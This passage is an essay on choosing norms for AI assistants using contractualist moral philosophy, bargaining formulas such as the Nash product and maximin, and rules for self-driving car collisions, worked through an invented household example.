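The reason for a norm is easy to leave out because the norm seems to work without it. Fisher and colleagues observe that competing moral theories can recommend exactly the same actions for different reasons, and ask whether a machine only needs to get the actions right. They describe a format by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that would also record which properties of the options matter in each context, and which combinations of those properties are better than others. One assistant might keep secrets to spare the speaker humiliation, and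 another because residents need to be able to confide. They could behave identically for years, until a former lodger dies and Ruth asks what he used to say about his debts. The first assistant would have no reason left to refuse, while the second would still have to consider whether the living residents would go on trusting it.

Ines also had to know the reason for the exception, which was to protect Marek, before she could object that fear of exposure would defeat it.

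## Listing the affected parties and comparing their objections

The record of the household norm lists two people whom the norm burdens, the speaker and the resident in danger. But the norm can also burden people who live elsewhere. For example, Marek might tell the assistant in confidence that the man next door drives his children to school drunk. The norm forbids the assistant to pass this on, because the exception covers only residents, so the children have at least as good a reason to object as Marek had over the tablets. Their objection will not be weighed unless someone adds them to the list of affected parties.

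Developers often list only the customer as an affected party. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned when its goals also take account of everyone it affects. In one example, a developer builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, finds that it sharply increases political polarisation, and carries on. The model is directly aligned because it does what the developer wanted, but it is not socially aligned.

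### Who is on the list

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian that all must approve what touches all. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form, applying it to governments. He thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately described problems with it. It seems to require one electorate for schools and another for zoning, and it suggests that people who pay more tax should have more say. Dahl also recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to take part in US elections.

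The principle is also circular. It is supposed to determine who the deciders are, but whom a decision affects depends on what the deciders choose and which options they consider. Whoever sets the agenda therefore also controls the list of affected parties. If the residents consider only exceptions for residents, the children next door seem unaffected, because none of the options makes any difference to them. Once someone proposes an exception for anyone in serious danger, the children stand to gain and belong on the list.

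The political theorist Robert Goodin avoids the circle by including everyone a decision might affect, which could give people all over the world a vote on a great many decisions. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but that it defeats the principle's original purpose of defining who belongs to a voting public.

Goodin's broad reading of who is affected causes less trouble in a contractualist test than in an election. An unaffected stranger can change an election by voting, but she has no personal reason to reject the norm, so including her in the test doesn't change the result. Leaving out the children next door, however, may remove the strongest objection. Designers can therefore start with a long list, provided they revise it whenever someone proposes another version of the norm. Dahl's worry about unequal stakes is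 also less serious here, because people with more to lose have stronger objections. These points don't satisfy a follower of Habermas, who wants the people on the list to take part in the argument themselves.

Designers cannot hand these choices to the AI system. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) examines proposals for systems that learn their ethics from society instead of from their programmers. He argues that society has no single view to learn, because the result depends on three decisions: whose views count (standing), how the system finds out what those views are (measurement), and how it combines them (aggregation). The system could later revise all three, but someone must first decide who takes part in the revision and by what rules. Baum gives the example of women in the United States, who first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

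His main example is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers. This design gives no standing to anyone else, including the people who suffer from the pollution. One study he cites found that such a car's energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how it was programmed. How the car measures its passengers' values can matter just as much as whose values it counts. If a passenger is an environmentalist who drives fast, the car will learn to drive fast if it records her driving, but to save energy if it asks her how she ought to drive.

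Baum uses "standing" to mean that someone's ethical views count. Scanlon's test depends on how living under a principle would affect a person, so their interests can count even if they have no view about the norm.

### Children, future people and animals

About a quarter of all people are under 15, and they cannot vote because they supposedly lack the capacity to judge. Baum thinks excluding them may not matter much as long as their parents have standing. But it would matter if a child told an AI assistant at home that she was afraid of her father. She would have a strong objection to a norm that entitles parents to hear everything their children say to the assistant, and her father would be the wrong person to raise it for her.

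A future lodger is fairly easy to include, because somebody will live in the room and the residents can ask what reasons that person would have. People in the distant future are harder to include. A large policy changes who meets whom, and therefore which people are born. Someone who lives badly because of the policy might not have existed without it, so it is unclear whether the policy made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model* that we cannot affect people several generations away at all, apart from those whom our ordinary concern for close descendants already covers. On his view, leaving the others out does not violate the all-affected principle.

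Some contractualists reply that their test for whether an act is permissible ignores which particular people will exist. The philosopher Corey Katz agrees, but disputes their further claim that breaking a contractualist principle therefore wrongs the particular person who exists as a result. He thinks that depends on the reasons the actual person has. A designer who only wants to know whether a norm is acceptable can set this dispute aside and consider the objections of whoever will be alive in 2150.

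Scanlon restricts his theory to rational beings, because only they can have reasons to accept or reject a moral standard. He still thinks that what happens to an animal can give people reasons that are morally objectionable to ignore, but he places these reasons in a wider part of morality, which he says he has no account of. In his 1998 book he also discussed trustees, who would reject principles on behalf of creatures that cannot assess reasons themselves.

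Baum describes a similar method, measurement by proxy, in which someone available reports what an unavailable party would say. He applies it to future people and to things that cannot feel. Cows can at least be observed, but designers who do not know what it is like to be a cow would have to make sweeping assumptions about what its behaviour means. Including the animals' values could change the results enormously. Robots running a factory farm might set the livestock free if they learned their values from the animals as well as from people. If they learned only from people, they might treat the livestock worse than farmhands do, since farmhands have some empathy.

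Animals also raise a problem for contractualism as a theory of how people actually make moral judgements, which is how Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum present their version in *Resource-rational contractualism*. Lloyd (2026), in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, objects that they understate how many ordinary judgements their theory cannot easily explain, including those about animals and future generations, and overstate how many rival theories cannot explain. If Lloyd is right, an assistant that judged norms only by what rational parties would agree to would miss some of what people condemn. If Marek neglects his dog, for example, perhaps nobody in the house has a personal reason to object. A designer could appoint a trustee to have the dog's suffering weighed against Marek's convenience, or write a separate rule against cruelty that allows no such weighing.

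### Personal, individual and generic

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) summarizes Scanlon's requirement that objections be personal, individual and generic. The first two conditions rule out appeals to the value of truth in itself or to total welfare. The third means that anyone in a similar position could raise the same objection. Ines therefore cannot object merely that she hates pity, but she can object that anyone whose debts become known risks humiliation. Marek's weak heart counts too, because other people could have the same medical condition.

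Generic reasons suit norms because norms bind people whom nobody can name in advance. They also prevent a resident from gaining an advantage by being unusually touchy. But someone has to decide how narrowly to describe each position. "A speaker with debts" is generic, but so is "a speaker with debts and a history of depression", whose objection is stronger. If the descriptions become narrow enough, each position has only one occupant, and requiring reasons to be generic excludes nothing.

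An objection can include everything that happens to a person under the norm, however small each instance. Scanlon gives the example of pollution, where each act may shorten a life by less than a minute but many acts together do serious harm to the same person. The burdens of a duty can add up in the same way. Rescuing one child from a pond is a small burden, but the burden grows if you walk every day past a pond where children play unsupervised and may need repeated rescues. Ines can therefore object to years of possible exposure as well as to what happens over the tablets.

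Most people will also occupy more than one position, since this year's speaker may be the resident in danger next year. Scanlon doubts that it is enough to ask each resident which rule she would choose for herself with both roles in mind. One person could reasonably give up secure possession of her organs for the right to demand an organ when she needs one, while another could reasonably refuse. A rule for everyone takes away that choice, which people have reason to want to keep. So even if Marek would gladly trade his secrets for better warnings, that doesn't mean he can reject a norm that protects Ruth's.

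### Comparing objections by argument

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues turn these conditions into a formal procedure, the Contractualist Argumentation Framework. It models a form of virtual bargaining, working out what absent parties would agree to by simulating a negotiation. In their example, a household assistant knows that one person has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it must decide whether to tell the person now talking to it, perhaps the smoker's partner.

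The procedure starts with a list of values, here privacy and autonomy. Each person has a weight for each value, which records how strongly that person thinks the information bears on it. Each person also has a threshold, below which the matter does not count as a moral reason. The threshold in the example is 2 throughout, and the weights are:

| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
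| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's concern about privacy falls below the threshold and is excluded. The other three entries become moral reasons, each belonging to one person and one value. The procedure never merges two people's reasons, so objections remain individual.

The next step is to build arguments. ASPIC⁺, an existing system for formal argumentation, chains rules together, starting from premises. Some premises are axioms, which no argument can challenge, while others are open to challenge. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues treat the facts as axioms: the information belongs to the smoker, the partner would receive it, and the smoker has not consented. The moral reasons are open to challenge. In words, the rules are:

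```
r1  x owns the information and would not receive it  ⇒  x has a privacy concern
r2  x has a privacy concern and a privacy reason  ⇒  do not disclose
r3  x owns the information and has consented  ⇒  r2 does not apply to x
r4  x would receive the information and has an autonomy reason  ⇒  disclose
```

Two arguments lead to a verdict. The smoker's argument leads from r1 and r2 to "do not disclose". The partner's leads from r4 to "disclose", because people who know more can make better-informed choices. The smoker also has an autonomy reason, but it supports neither verdict because the smoker would not receive the information.

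In ASPIC⁺, one argument can attack another by denying a premise (undermining), by contradicting its conclusion (rebutting), or by showing that one of its rules does not apply (undercutting). A successful attack is called a defeat. Undercutting always succeeds, but the other two attacks succeed only if the attacking argument is at least as strong as its target. Here the strength of an argument is the weight of its moral reason. The smoker's argument has strength 3 and the partner's has strength 2, so the smoker's argument defeats the partner's and the partner's attack fails.

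The last step finds the grounded extension, the set of arguments that a cautious reasoner would accept. It starts with the arguments that nothing defeats, then adds any argument whose attackers are all defeated by arguments already in the set, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The smoker's argument is in this set and the partner's is not, so the assistant keeps the secret.

If the partner's weight for autonomy in this example were 3, each argument would defeat the other, so neither would enter the grounded extension and the assistant would have no verdict. If the smoker had consented, r3 would undercut the argument from privacy and the assistant would disclose.

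Marcos-Vidal and colleagues adapt an earlier method that gives each person a separate set of arguments and accepts only those that survive in every set. They think this is too cautious. A self-driving car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paint might reach no decision, because the owner has a weak objection to the scratch. If all the objections are in one set instead, the pedestrian's objection defeats the owner's.

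### Where the weights come from

The cigarette verdict depends on one weight being 3 and the other 2. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that in practice designers will usually set the weights, or the system will infer them from context. Even if the two people chose their own numbers, comparing those numbers would assume that both people use the scale the same way. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues also concede that their link between the ranking of arguments and what someone could reasonably reject is only informal.

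People who set their own weights can exaggerate them. The partner could get the secret by claiming a weight of 4, a weakness that Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a 2024 paper by Baum, describes a similar danger on a larger scale, in which someone manipulates society's values to bias the systems that learn from them. Understated weights are harder to notice. If Ruth has learned to expect little, she might give her own privacy a weight of 1. The threshold would then remove her objection before the comparison began, so it would not appear in any argument.

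The weights also fit poorly with the requirement that reasons be generic. Privacy is a reason anyone could have, but each weight measures how strongly one particular person feels about it, while Scanlon's test depends on how good a reason anyone in the smoker's position would have. A designer could attach weights to positions instead of people, but would then have to judge how much exposure matters to a person in each position, which is a large part of what the test was supposed to settle.

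Marcos-Vidal and colleagues list other limits. The procedure gives a single verdict on a single act, without back-and-forth, and does not account for how a series of disclosures would add up. In the household, this leaves out the residents' interest in being able to confide at all, unless someone has built it into the weights. The procedure also cannot discover a value that the designers omitted. The cigarette example, for instance, leaves out the health risks of smoking. The paper offers a worked example but no trial with real households. The procedure does provide a clear record of whose reason outweighed whose, so the partner can dispute the number 2 instead of the whole decision.

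### One large loss or many small ones

The framework compares objections one against one and ignores how many people share them. Suppose a norm would cost one person 10 points, and the only alternative would cost 1,000 people 0.1 points each. Going by the strongest objection, the one person can reject the norm, because 10 is more than 0.1. Going by the sum, the norm should stand, because the alternative costs 100 points in total. The two methods can disagree in other cases as well:

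| One side | Other side | Strongest objection protects | Smaller total loss protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person loses 10 | 1,000 people lose 0.1 each | The one | The thousand |
| 1 person loses 10 | 1,000 people lose 9 each | The one | The thousand |
| 1 person loses 10 | 5 people lose 10 each | Neither | The five |

A case in Scanlon's 1998 book resembles the first row. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would mean turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him at once, however many people were watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quoted the passage during that year's tournament and doubted, perhaps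 not quite seriously, that it matched most people's moral convictions.

The other two rows are harder for Scanlon. In *Justifiability to each person*, Parfit (2003) argued that if each objection to a principle can appeal only to one person's stake, rescuers may have to give everyone an equal chance of survival, even though this saves fewer lives. For example, they would toss a coin to decide whether to save one stranger on a rock or five on another.

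Scanlon now calls the ban on adding up objections a mistake. He had compared each objector's reason only with the strongest reason on the other side, and he came to think this contradicted his own requirement to take everyone's reasons into account. Suppose A is on one rock and B and C are on another. If A wants to reject a principle that saves the larger group, A must consider both B's and C's reasons to live. B's reason balances A's and C's is left over, so A's rejection is unreasonable. Scanlon does not find this kind of adding suspicious, because one person is considering several reasons. For example, a father might go home early because his wife wants help and his daughter wants him to hear her practise, when neither reason alone would have been enough.

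It is less obvious that someone in the larger group can reject a principle that lets the rescuer save the smaller group. Suppose W, X, Y and Z are on one rock and A, B and C are on the other. W cannot claim the reasons of X, Y and Z as W's own. But if W rejects the principle, A, B and C die while X, Y and Z live. The reasons of A, B and C balance those of X, Y and Z, which leaves W's reason unopposed. The same is true of X, Y and Z, so each of them can reject the principle. The number of people on each rock therefore matters, even though no one's objection appeals to a combined loss that no single person suffers.

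Scanlon's argument only works when the losses are the same size, so it settles the third row of the table but not the second. When the losses are unequal, someone has to say how many cases of paraplegia, for example, balance one death, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general answer.

Scanlon also needs a new explanation of why the station should rescue Jones, since millions of small disappointments might now outweigh Jones's pain. He answers that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. The station has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and may have taken their money for it, so their claim resembles a promise. Relieving Jones's agony is a good enough reason to break that promise to each viewer, which leaves no claims to add up. When the station merely needs to do routine maintenance, the claims remain, and it should choose a time when few people are watching.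 Scanlon admits that relevance is broadly a moral question, and that this weakens his attempt to explain right and wrong by starting from people's reasons. A system built on his revised theory would need someone to tell it which losses to ignore and how much weight to give the others.

Some philosophers would ignore a loss if it is too small compared with the largest one at stake. In a thesis on contractualism, Van Gils argues that no version of this view works with more than two groups. Suppose a loss counts only if it is at least half as large as the loss it competes with. Then three people who would each lose 6 outweigh one who would lose 10, and ten people who would each lose 3 outweigh the three. But the one person outweighs the ten, because 3 is less than half of 10. Each group therefore loses to another. Van Gils recommends giving up Scanlon's verdict about Jones to get a method that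 can handle any number of groups.

### Risks before and after the event

Suppose a manufacturer installs the household norm in a million homes and expects one false alarm, which will expose a harmless secret and ruin someone's life, though nobody knows whose. Ex ante contractualists judge by people's prospects before the event, so they consider each resident's objection to a one-in-a-million risk. Ex post contractualists judge by outcomes, so they consider the objection of the person whose life the alarm will ruin.

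Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, examines the dispute through three cases from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In each, a government must avert a disaster that would kill millions. One option will certainly cost Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, a leg. The other puts forty million Californians at risk:

- In Dust, a cloud will kill exactly one Californian, who has a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is.
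- In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel will pick one Californian to die, and nothing determines the result in advance.
- In Guns, each Californian has a separate gun pointed at them, which fires with a probability of one in forty million.

On the usual ex ante view, each Californian in Dust has a weaker objection than people have to many everyday risks, while Bob objects to an injury he is certain to suffer. The view therefore implies that the government should let a Californian die to save Bob's leg, which seems wrong. Adding up the forty million small objections would avoid this result, but the same method would leave Jones in the transmitter room until the match ended. On an ex post view, the person who will die has a stronger objection than Bob, so Bob should lose his leg.

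Steuwer proposes an ex ante view based on objective chances instead of what the government knows. In Dust, the person with the predisposition already exists and faces certain death, so their objection counts in full and Bob loses his leg. In Wheel, nobody's chance of dying is greater than one in forty million until the wheel spins, and Steuwer accepts that the government may then choose California. Otsuka thinks the government should still spare the Californian. Anyone who finds the two cases morally alike because one person dies in each will find Steuwer's distinction hard to accept.

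The Guns case is difficult for the ex post view because there may be no deaths. The chance of at least one death is 63%, of at least two 26%, and of at least three 8%. Some ex post contractualists count a victim's objection only when there is certain to be a victim. Steuwer replies that certainty can disappear for trivial reasons. A coin toss may seem certain to harm one of two people, but the coin could land on its edge and harm neither. He thinks ex post contractualists should instead discount the objection of "the worst-off Californian", whoever that turns out to be, by the chance that nobody dies. If death counts as 100, that objection counts as 63, the second worst-off Californian's as 26, and the third's as 8, though none of these objections belongs to a particular person before the guns fire.

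The difference between Dust and Wheel matters in practice for the manufacturer. If false alarms happen because the assistant mishears people with a certain accent, the likely victims already exist, and an average risk of one in a million hides the far greater risk they face. They have a separate position that belongs on the list. Software errors usually have causes of this kind, so a manufacturer should look for such causes before treating a risk as equally small for everyone.

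The ex ante view has other critics. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* grants that it removes a paradox in Scanlon's original ex post version, in which an act's wrongness depends on its consequences, but argues that equally serious problems restrict it to a few stylised cases that people rarely meet outside philosophy. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* objects that the view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. If a one-in-a-million risk was acceptable to Ines beforehand, the ex ante view leaves it unclear what she can demand if she loses her job because of a false alarm. The manufacturer could include a duty to compensate her in the norm, which would also give her a better reason to accept the risk.

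## Scoring norms with bargaining formulas

Bargaining formulas use arithmetic to balance losses of different sizes, a task for which Scanlon has no general method. A designer assigns a number to each person's gain under each candidate norm, combines the numbers into one score per norm, and picks the norm with the highest score. The result depends on how the formula combines the gains and on the starting point for measuring them.

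### Sum, product and lowest gain

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes a health department that can lower the cost of a medical visit for three groups of equal size. One proposal saves two groups $101 each and the third $1. Another saves each group $51.

| | Gains | Sum | Product | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven proposal | 101, 101, 1 | 203 | 10,201 | 1 |
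| Even proposal | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 | 51 |

The utilitarian sum adds up the gains and ranks the uneven proposal higher. The Nash product, which multiplies the gains, and the maximin rule, which uses only the lowest gain, both rank the even proposal higher.

The Nash product multiplies everyone's gains, so it responds to proportional changes rather than absolute ones. Moving from the even proposal to the uneven one nearly doubles the savings of two groups but divides the third group's savings by 51, so the product falls. A gain of zero makes the product zero, so a norm that leaves one person no better off cannot score higher than a norm that benefits everyone. This is close to requiring unanimous agreement, which is why Moore and colleagues treat the Nash product as a contractualist formula.

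A single formula, which they take from the economist Hervé Moulin, links all three rules. In its usual form it is:

score = (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / (1−α)

Here uᵢ is the gain of person i, and α measures aversion to inequality. When α is 0, the score is the sum. The formula would divide by zero when α is 1, but as α approaches 1 it ranks options in the same order as log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ, which is highest when the product is highest. As α increases further, the smallest gain matters more, and in the limit the formula becomes the maximin rule. In the health example, the even proposal starts to score higher than the uneven one when α is about 0.47. A designer who picks one of the three rules is therefore deciding how much inequality to tolerate.

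### Nash's axioms

The Nash product also has a theorem behind it. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed four conditions for a bargain between two people who can, if they like, settle matters by lottery:

- Neither person could do better without the other doing worse.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Changing the units of one person's utility, or its zero point, does not change the bargain.
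- Removing an option they would not have chosen does not change the bargain.

Nash proved that the only rule satisfying all four conditions is to maximise the product of each person's gain over what they would get without a deal.

The condition about units partly solves a problem with comparing objections by weight, where a person could win by using bigger numbers. Suppose the third group in the health example multiplies all its figures by 10. Both products become ten times larger, so the even proposal still wins. But the sum for the uneven proposal rises from 203 to 212, while the sum for the even proposal rises from 153 to 612, so the even proposal now wins by that measure. Rescaling can also change the result under the maximin rule. If the first group divides its figures by 100, the lowest gain is 1 under the uneven proposal and 0.51 under the even one, so the uneven proposal wins.

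People can still cheat by misreporting how much they would gain from one norm relative to another. If Marek claims that a norm he dislikes would gain him nothing, the product of everyone's gains from that norm falls to zero.

Because the formula ignores units, it also ignores how much each person has at stake. If Marek's figures are ten times larger than Ines's because he might die and she would only be embarrassed, the formula treats the difference as a choice of scale. Scanlon's test is supposed to take such differences into account.

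### The disagreement point

The disagreement point can decide which norm has the higher product. Suppose two people are choosing between a norm that gives them scores of 10 and 4 and a norm that gives them 6 each. If both would get 0 without a deal, the products are 40 and 36, so the unequal norm wins. If the second person would instead get 2 without a deal, the gains become (10, 2) and (6, 4), with products of 20 and 24. The equal norm now wins, and the second person gets 6 rather than 4 because she needs an agreement less.

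The same thing happens in the household. Ines's phone gives her a score of 7 without a norm. Suppose that she would score only 4 if she had no phone, and that all the other scores stay the same. The gains of Ines, Marek and Ruth, in that order, would be:

| | Strict norm | Norm with exception |
|---|---|---|
| Ines has a phone | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 | 0 × 3 × 2 = 0 |
| Ines has no phone | 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |

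Each norm affects each person the same way in both cases. Only Ines's alternative has changed, but with the phone she gets the strict norm, which she prefers, and Marek loses the exception that protects him. Under the sum, the strict norm leads by one point whether or not she has a phone, because subtracting the same starting scores from both norms doesn't change the difference between them.

Someone also has to decide what happens if the residents don't agree. They could go without an assistant, keep last year's settings, or use the manufacturer's default. A manufacturer that chooses the default can influence the bargain without stating an opinion on any norm.

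### Should a better alternative buy a better norm?

A follower of Scanlon would give the leverage from Ines's phone no weight. Counting such leverage also harms the people who are already worst placed. A patient in an emergency cannot switch hospitals, while a hospital can usually find another software supplier. A bargain between the hospital and the patient over medical records would tend to favour the hospital, even though the patient has more to lose.

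Contractarians such as Gauthier can reply that people have little reason to keep an agreement that ignores their alternatives. If the assistant adopts the exception, Ines can confide in her phone instead, and Marek will get no warning. Gauthier's fair starting point also rules out some leverage, because nobody may improve their own position by worsening someone else's. Ines may count her phone as an alternative, but Marek may not gain an advantage by threatening to smash it. Gauthier's formula, unlike Nash's, minimises the largest share of their possible gain that anyone has to give up, but it selects the same norms as the Nash product in both versions of the household.

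Some evidence suggests that people take bargaining power into account in their ordinary moral judgements. *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* (Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2025) reports five experiments with 3,025 Americans. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them must climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has more to lose if they cannot agree, so his bargaining position is weaker.

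Across seven such stories, participants rated how appropriate it would be for one person to ask the other to do the unpleasant job. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 60 when the person asking had the stronger position and 42 when he had the weaker one. The averages for flatly refusing to do the job were 53 and 32. But contrary to what Le Pargneux and Cushman had predicted, the ratings hardly changed when the weaker person's position was made even weaker, for example when Frank had lost his wedding ring rather than a bracelet. The size of the gap between the two positions does affect the Nash product. Participants may also have been following a simpler rule, that whoever gains most from a job should do it.

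*Hard bargains and even splits*, a preprint on the same question, reports a test that is harder to explain in this way. In the test, 6,304 people in nine countries judged the morally best way to split a fixed amount. When the split required agreement, they favoured the party with more bargaining power, and their answers closely matched bargaining theory's predictions. When a donor decided alone, they favoured the disadvantaged party or an equal split. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) describe the same reversal in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*.

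These findings give contractarians only limited support. They concern what people judge to be right, and Scanlon could answer that many people judge wrongly. They also suggest that people let power influence their judgments only when they see the situation as a negotiation. A manufacturer that sets one norm for a million homes is more like the donor than a party to a bargain, so residents might well expect it to ignore Ines's phone.

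### Which formula matches people's idea of a compromise

Moore and colleagues tested the sum against the product directly. In each scenario, a health department has three proposals that affect three equal groups. The proposals shorten waits or journeys, lower costs, or lengthen lives. Participants chose the "best compromise".

The researchers generated two sets of scenarios by computer. In the Focused set, every gain was 1, 51 or 101, and the sum and the product had different winners in 162 of 19,657 scenarios. In the Random set, gains ranged from 1 to 101, and the sum and the product had different winners in about 17% of scenarios.

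The participants were American workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Of 3,239 people who took a test on reading charts, 646 passed. The main study had four conditions with 102 participants in each. Some participants saw a chart that showed the sum as an area, some saw a three-dimensional chart that showed the product as a volume, some saw both, and some saw only the numbers. In the Focused scenarios they answered as follows, where guessing would give 33%:

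| | With charts | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas disagree: chose the product's winner | 67–76% | 54% |
| Formulas disagree: chose the sum's winner | 11–18% | 17% |
| Formulas agree: chose the shared winner | 64–76% | 42% |

People preferred the option with the highest product even when the only chart they saw emphasised the sum. But when the same option scored highest under both formulas, fewer than half of the people who saw no charts chose it, so many of them were probably not following either formula.

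The Focused scenarios are also a narrower test than they seem. Because only three gains are possible, the formulas have different winners only when the choice is between two groups gaining 101 while the third gains 1, and everyone gaining 51. The product's winner is therefore always the equal split, which is also the maximin winner and the choice of anyone who simply likes equal shares.

The Random scenarios separate the rules better. Moore and colleagues report the same trend there, and a strong preference for the product over the maximin rule. They also tried a formula that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum. At two settings of the penalty, it had the same winner as the product in every Focused scenario they checked, so those answers can't be used to tell which of the two formulas people were closer to. The participants were also outsiders choosing a compromise, and a member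 of the group that gains $1 might answer differently if asked whether she could accept the proposal.

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to five language models, the newest from early 2024. When the formulas gave different answers, GPT-4, with no description of the formulas, chose the option with the highest product in 63 of 72 responses and never the one with the highest sum, a stronger preference than people showed. When the same option had the highest product and the highest sum, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 of 40 responses, which is close to guessing. Claude 3 had similar results (67 of 72 and 18 of 40), while the oldest model, davinci-002, seemed to guess throughout.

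GPT-4 did well when asked to find the largest area or volume, so arithmetic was not the main problem. A preference for equal splits could explain both results, because every Focused scenario where the formulas disagree includes an equal split, while the other scenarios do not have to. These models are now several generations old and no replication with newer ones seems to have appeared, so the results are weak evidence of how a current assistant would choose.

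The choice of formula often makes no difference. In three existing datasets that Moore and colleagues examined, the option with the highest sum differed from the option with the highest product in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, 3 of 291, and 89 of 12,600. But even a rate of one in a hundred would produce many disputed decisions across a million homes.

### Leben's rule for collisions

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed the maximin rule for self-driving cars that cannot avoid a collision. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) explains his procedure with a car that can either brake too late and hit four pedestrians, or swerve into a wall and probably kill its passenger. The invented chances of survival are in the first two columns:

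| | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 | 0.000006 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 | 0.0096 |

The car finds the lowest chance of survival under each action and chooses the action for which that chance is highest, which here is to slow down. If actions tie, it compares their next-lowest chances. If they are still tied, it chooses at random.

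Slowing down would kill about four people on average, and swerving about one. Swerving scores better on both the sum and the product. The maximin result also depends on a tiny difference. If the pedestrians' chance of surviving a collision were 0.01 and the passenger's 0.05, the car would swerve.

Leben considers the objection that a car's decision should also depend on how many years of life each person has left. Leben answers that it could, using the quality-adjusted life years that health services already calculate. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that people might then have to carry devices that transmit their scores to passing cars, which would do serious social harm. Another objection is that the rule favors people who are easier to kill, which might discourage people from protecting themselves. But such dilemmas are rare, and precautions help in every other kind of accident.

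The last objection is that the rule lets more people die. Leben replies that any rule will sometimes give counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that people who did not know which position they would occupy might prefer maximin. This appeal to the veil of ignorance seems weak. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 24% chance of survival if the car slowed down and a 79% chance if it swerved. Rawls could avoid this calculation by denying his choosers any knowledge of the odds, but the car's designers know that one passenger and four pedestrians are at risk.

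Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, gives a more general defence. He argues that moral intuitions evolved to enforce cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that engineers should look for the best solution to that problem instead of copying the intuitions. He thinks maximin is the best solution, so an intuition against it would not be decisive. His case therefore depends on whether maximin secures cooperation best, but four pedestrians who must die for a difference of four percentage points have little reason to cooperate.

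Keeling rejects the proposal in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Other critics object to its reliance on dilemmas about unavoidable crashes, which, as Krügel explains, they think neglect the role of risk in road traffic. In *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, Poszler (2024) notes that a self-driving car also has to set its distance from other road users. Such choices distribute small risks on every journey, and a rule for them would affect far more people than a rule for choosing whom to hit.

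### Choosing a whole set of norms

An assistant follows many norms at once, and they can interact. *Value-aligned AI*, by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, describes methods for choosing a whole set of norms. A set is sound if no two of its norms exclude each other and none is redundant. The task is to find the sound set that best serves a society's values, given a ranking of those values.

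Their quantitative method assigns higher numbers to higher-ranked values. The decision maker then states how strongly each norm promotes or demotes each value. These figures determine each norm's score, and a set's score is the sum of its norms' scores. A computer searches for the sound set with the highest total.

This method is flawed because several less important norms can together outscore one important norm. For example, suppose the household ranks privacy above convenience, and the confidentiality norm scores 10. Three other norms require the assistant to read out letters about bills, announce who has phoned, and remind residents of one another's medical appointments. Each scores 4 for convenience and is incompatible with the confidentiality norm. Together they score 12, so the assistant would read out Ines's letters from the bank.

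Serramia and colleagues therefore prefer a qualitative method, in which the decision maker uses labels such as "promotes" instead of numbers. The method ranks norms by the values they serve, starting with the most important value, and then ranks sets by their best norms in a similar way. The confidentiality norm now outweighs any number of convenient norms. This fixes the problem with the bills, but a minor benefit to a top-ranked value can also outweigh large benefits to the values below it. Finer labels, which Serramia and colleagues allow, would reduce that risk.

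Neither method tests whether the people affected could accept the result. Serramia and colleagues assume that every candidate norm is acceptable on its own and that someone has supplied the society's ranking of values, but in the household, Ines and Marek disagree about that ranking. Norms that are acceptable separately may also be unacceptable together if one person bears the burden of all of them.

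A designer could instead apply the Nash product to whole sets of norms, using each person's total gain from the set, which lets residents trade. With her phone, Ines gains nothing from the norm with the exception, so on its own that norm's product is zero. Suppose the residents can add a second norm, that the assistant never discusses anyone's money. It is worth 3 points to Ines and nothing to the others. If each person's points add up, then with the money norm added, the strict norm scores 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 and the norm with the exception scores 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. The higher-scoring set gives Marek his warning, and the money norm gives Ines a reason to agree to it.

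## Asking what would happen if everyone did it

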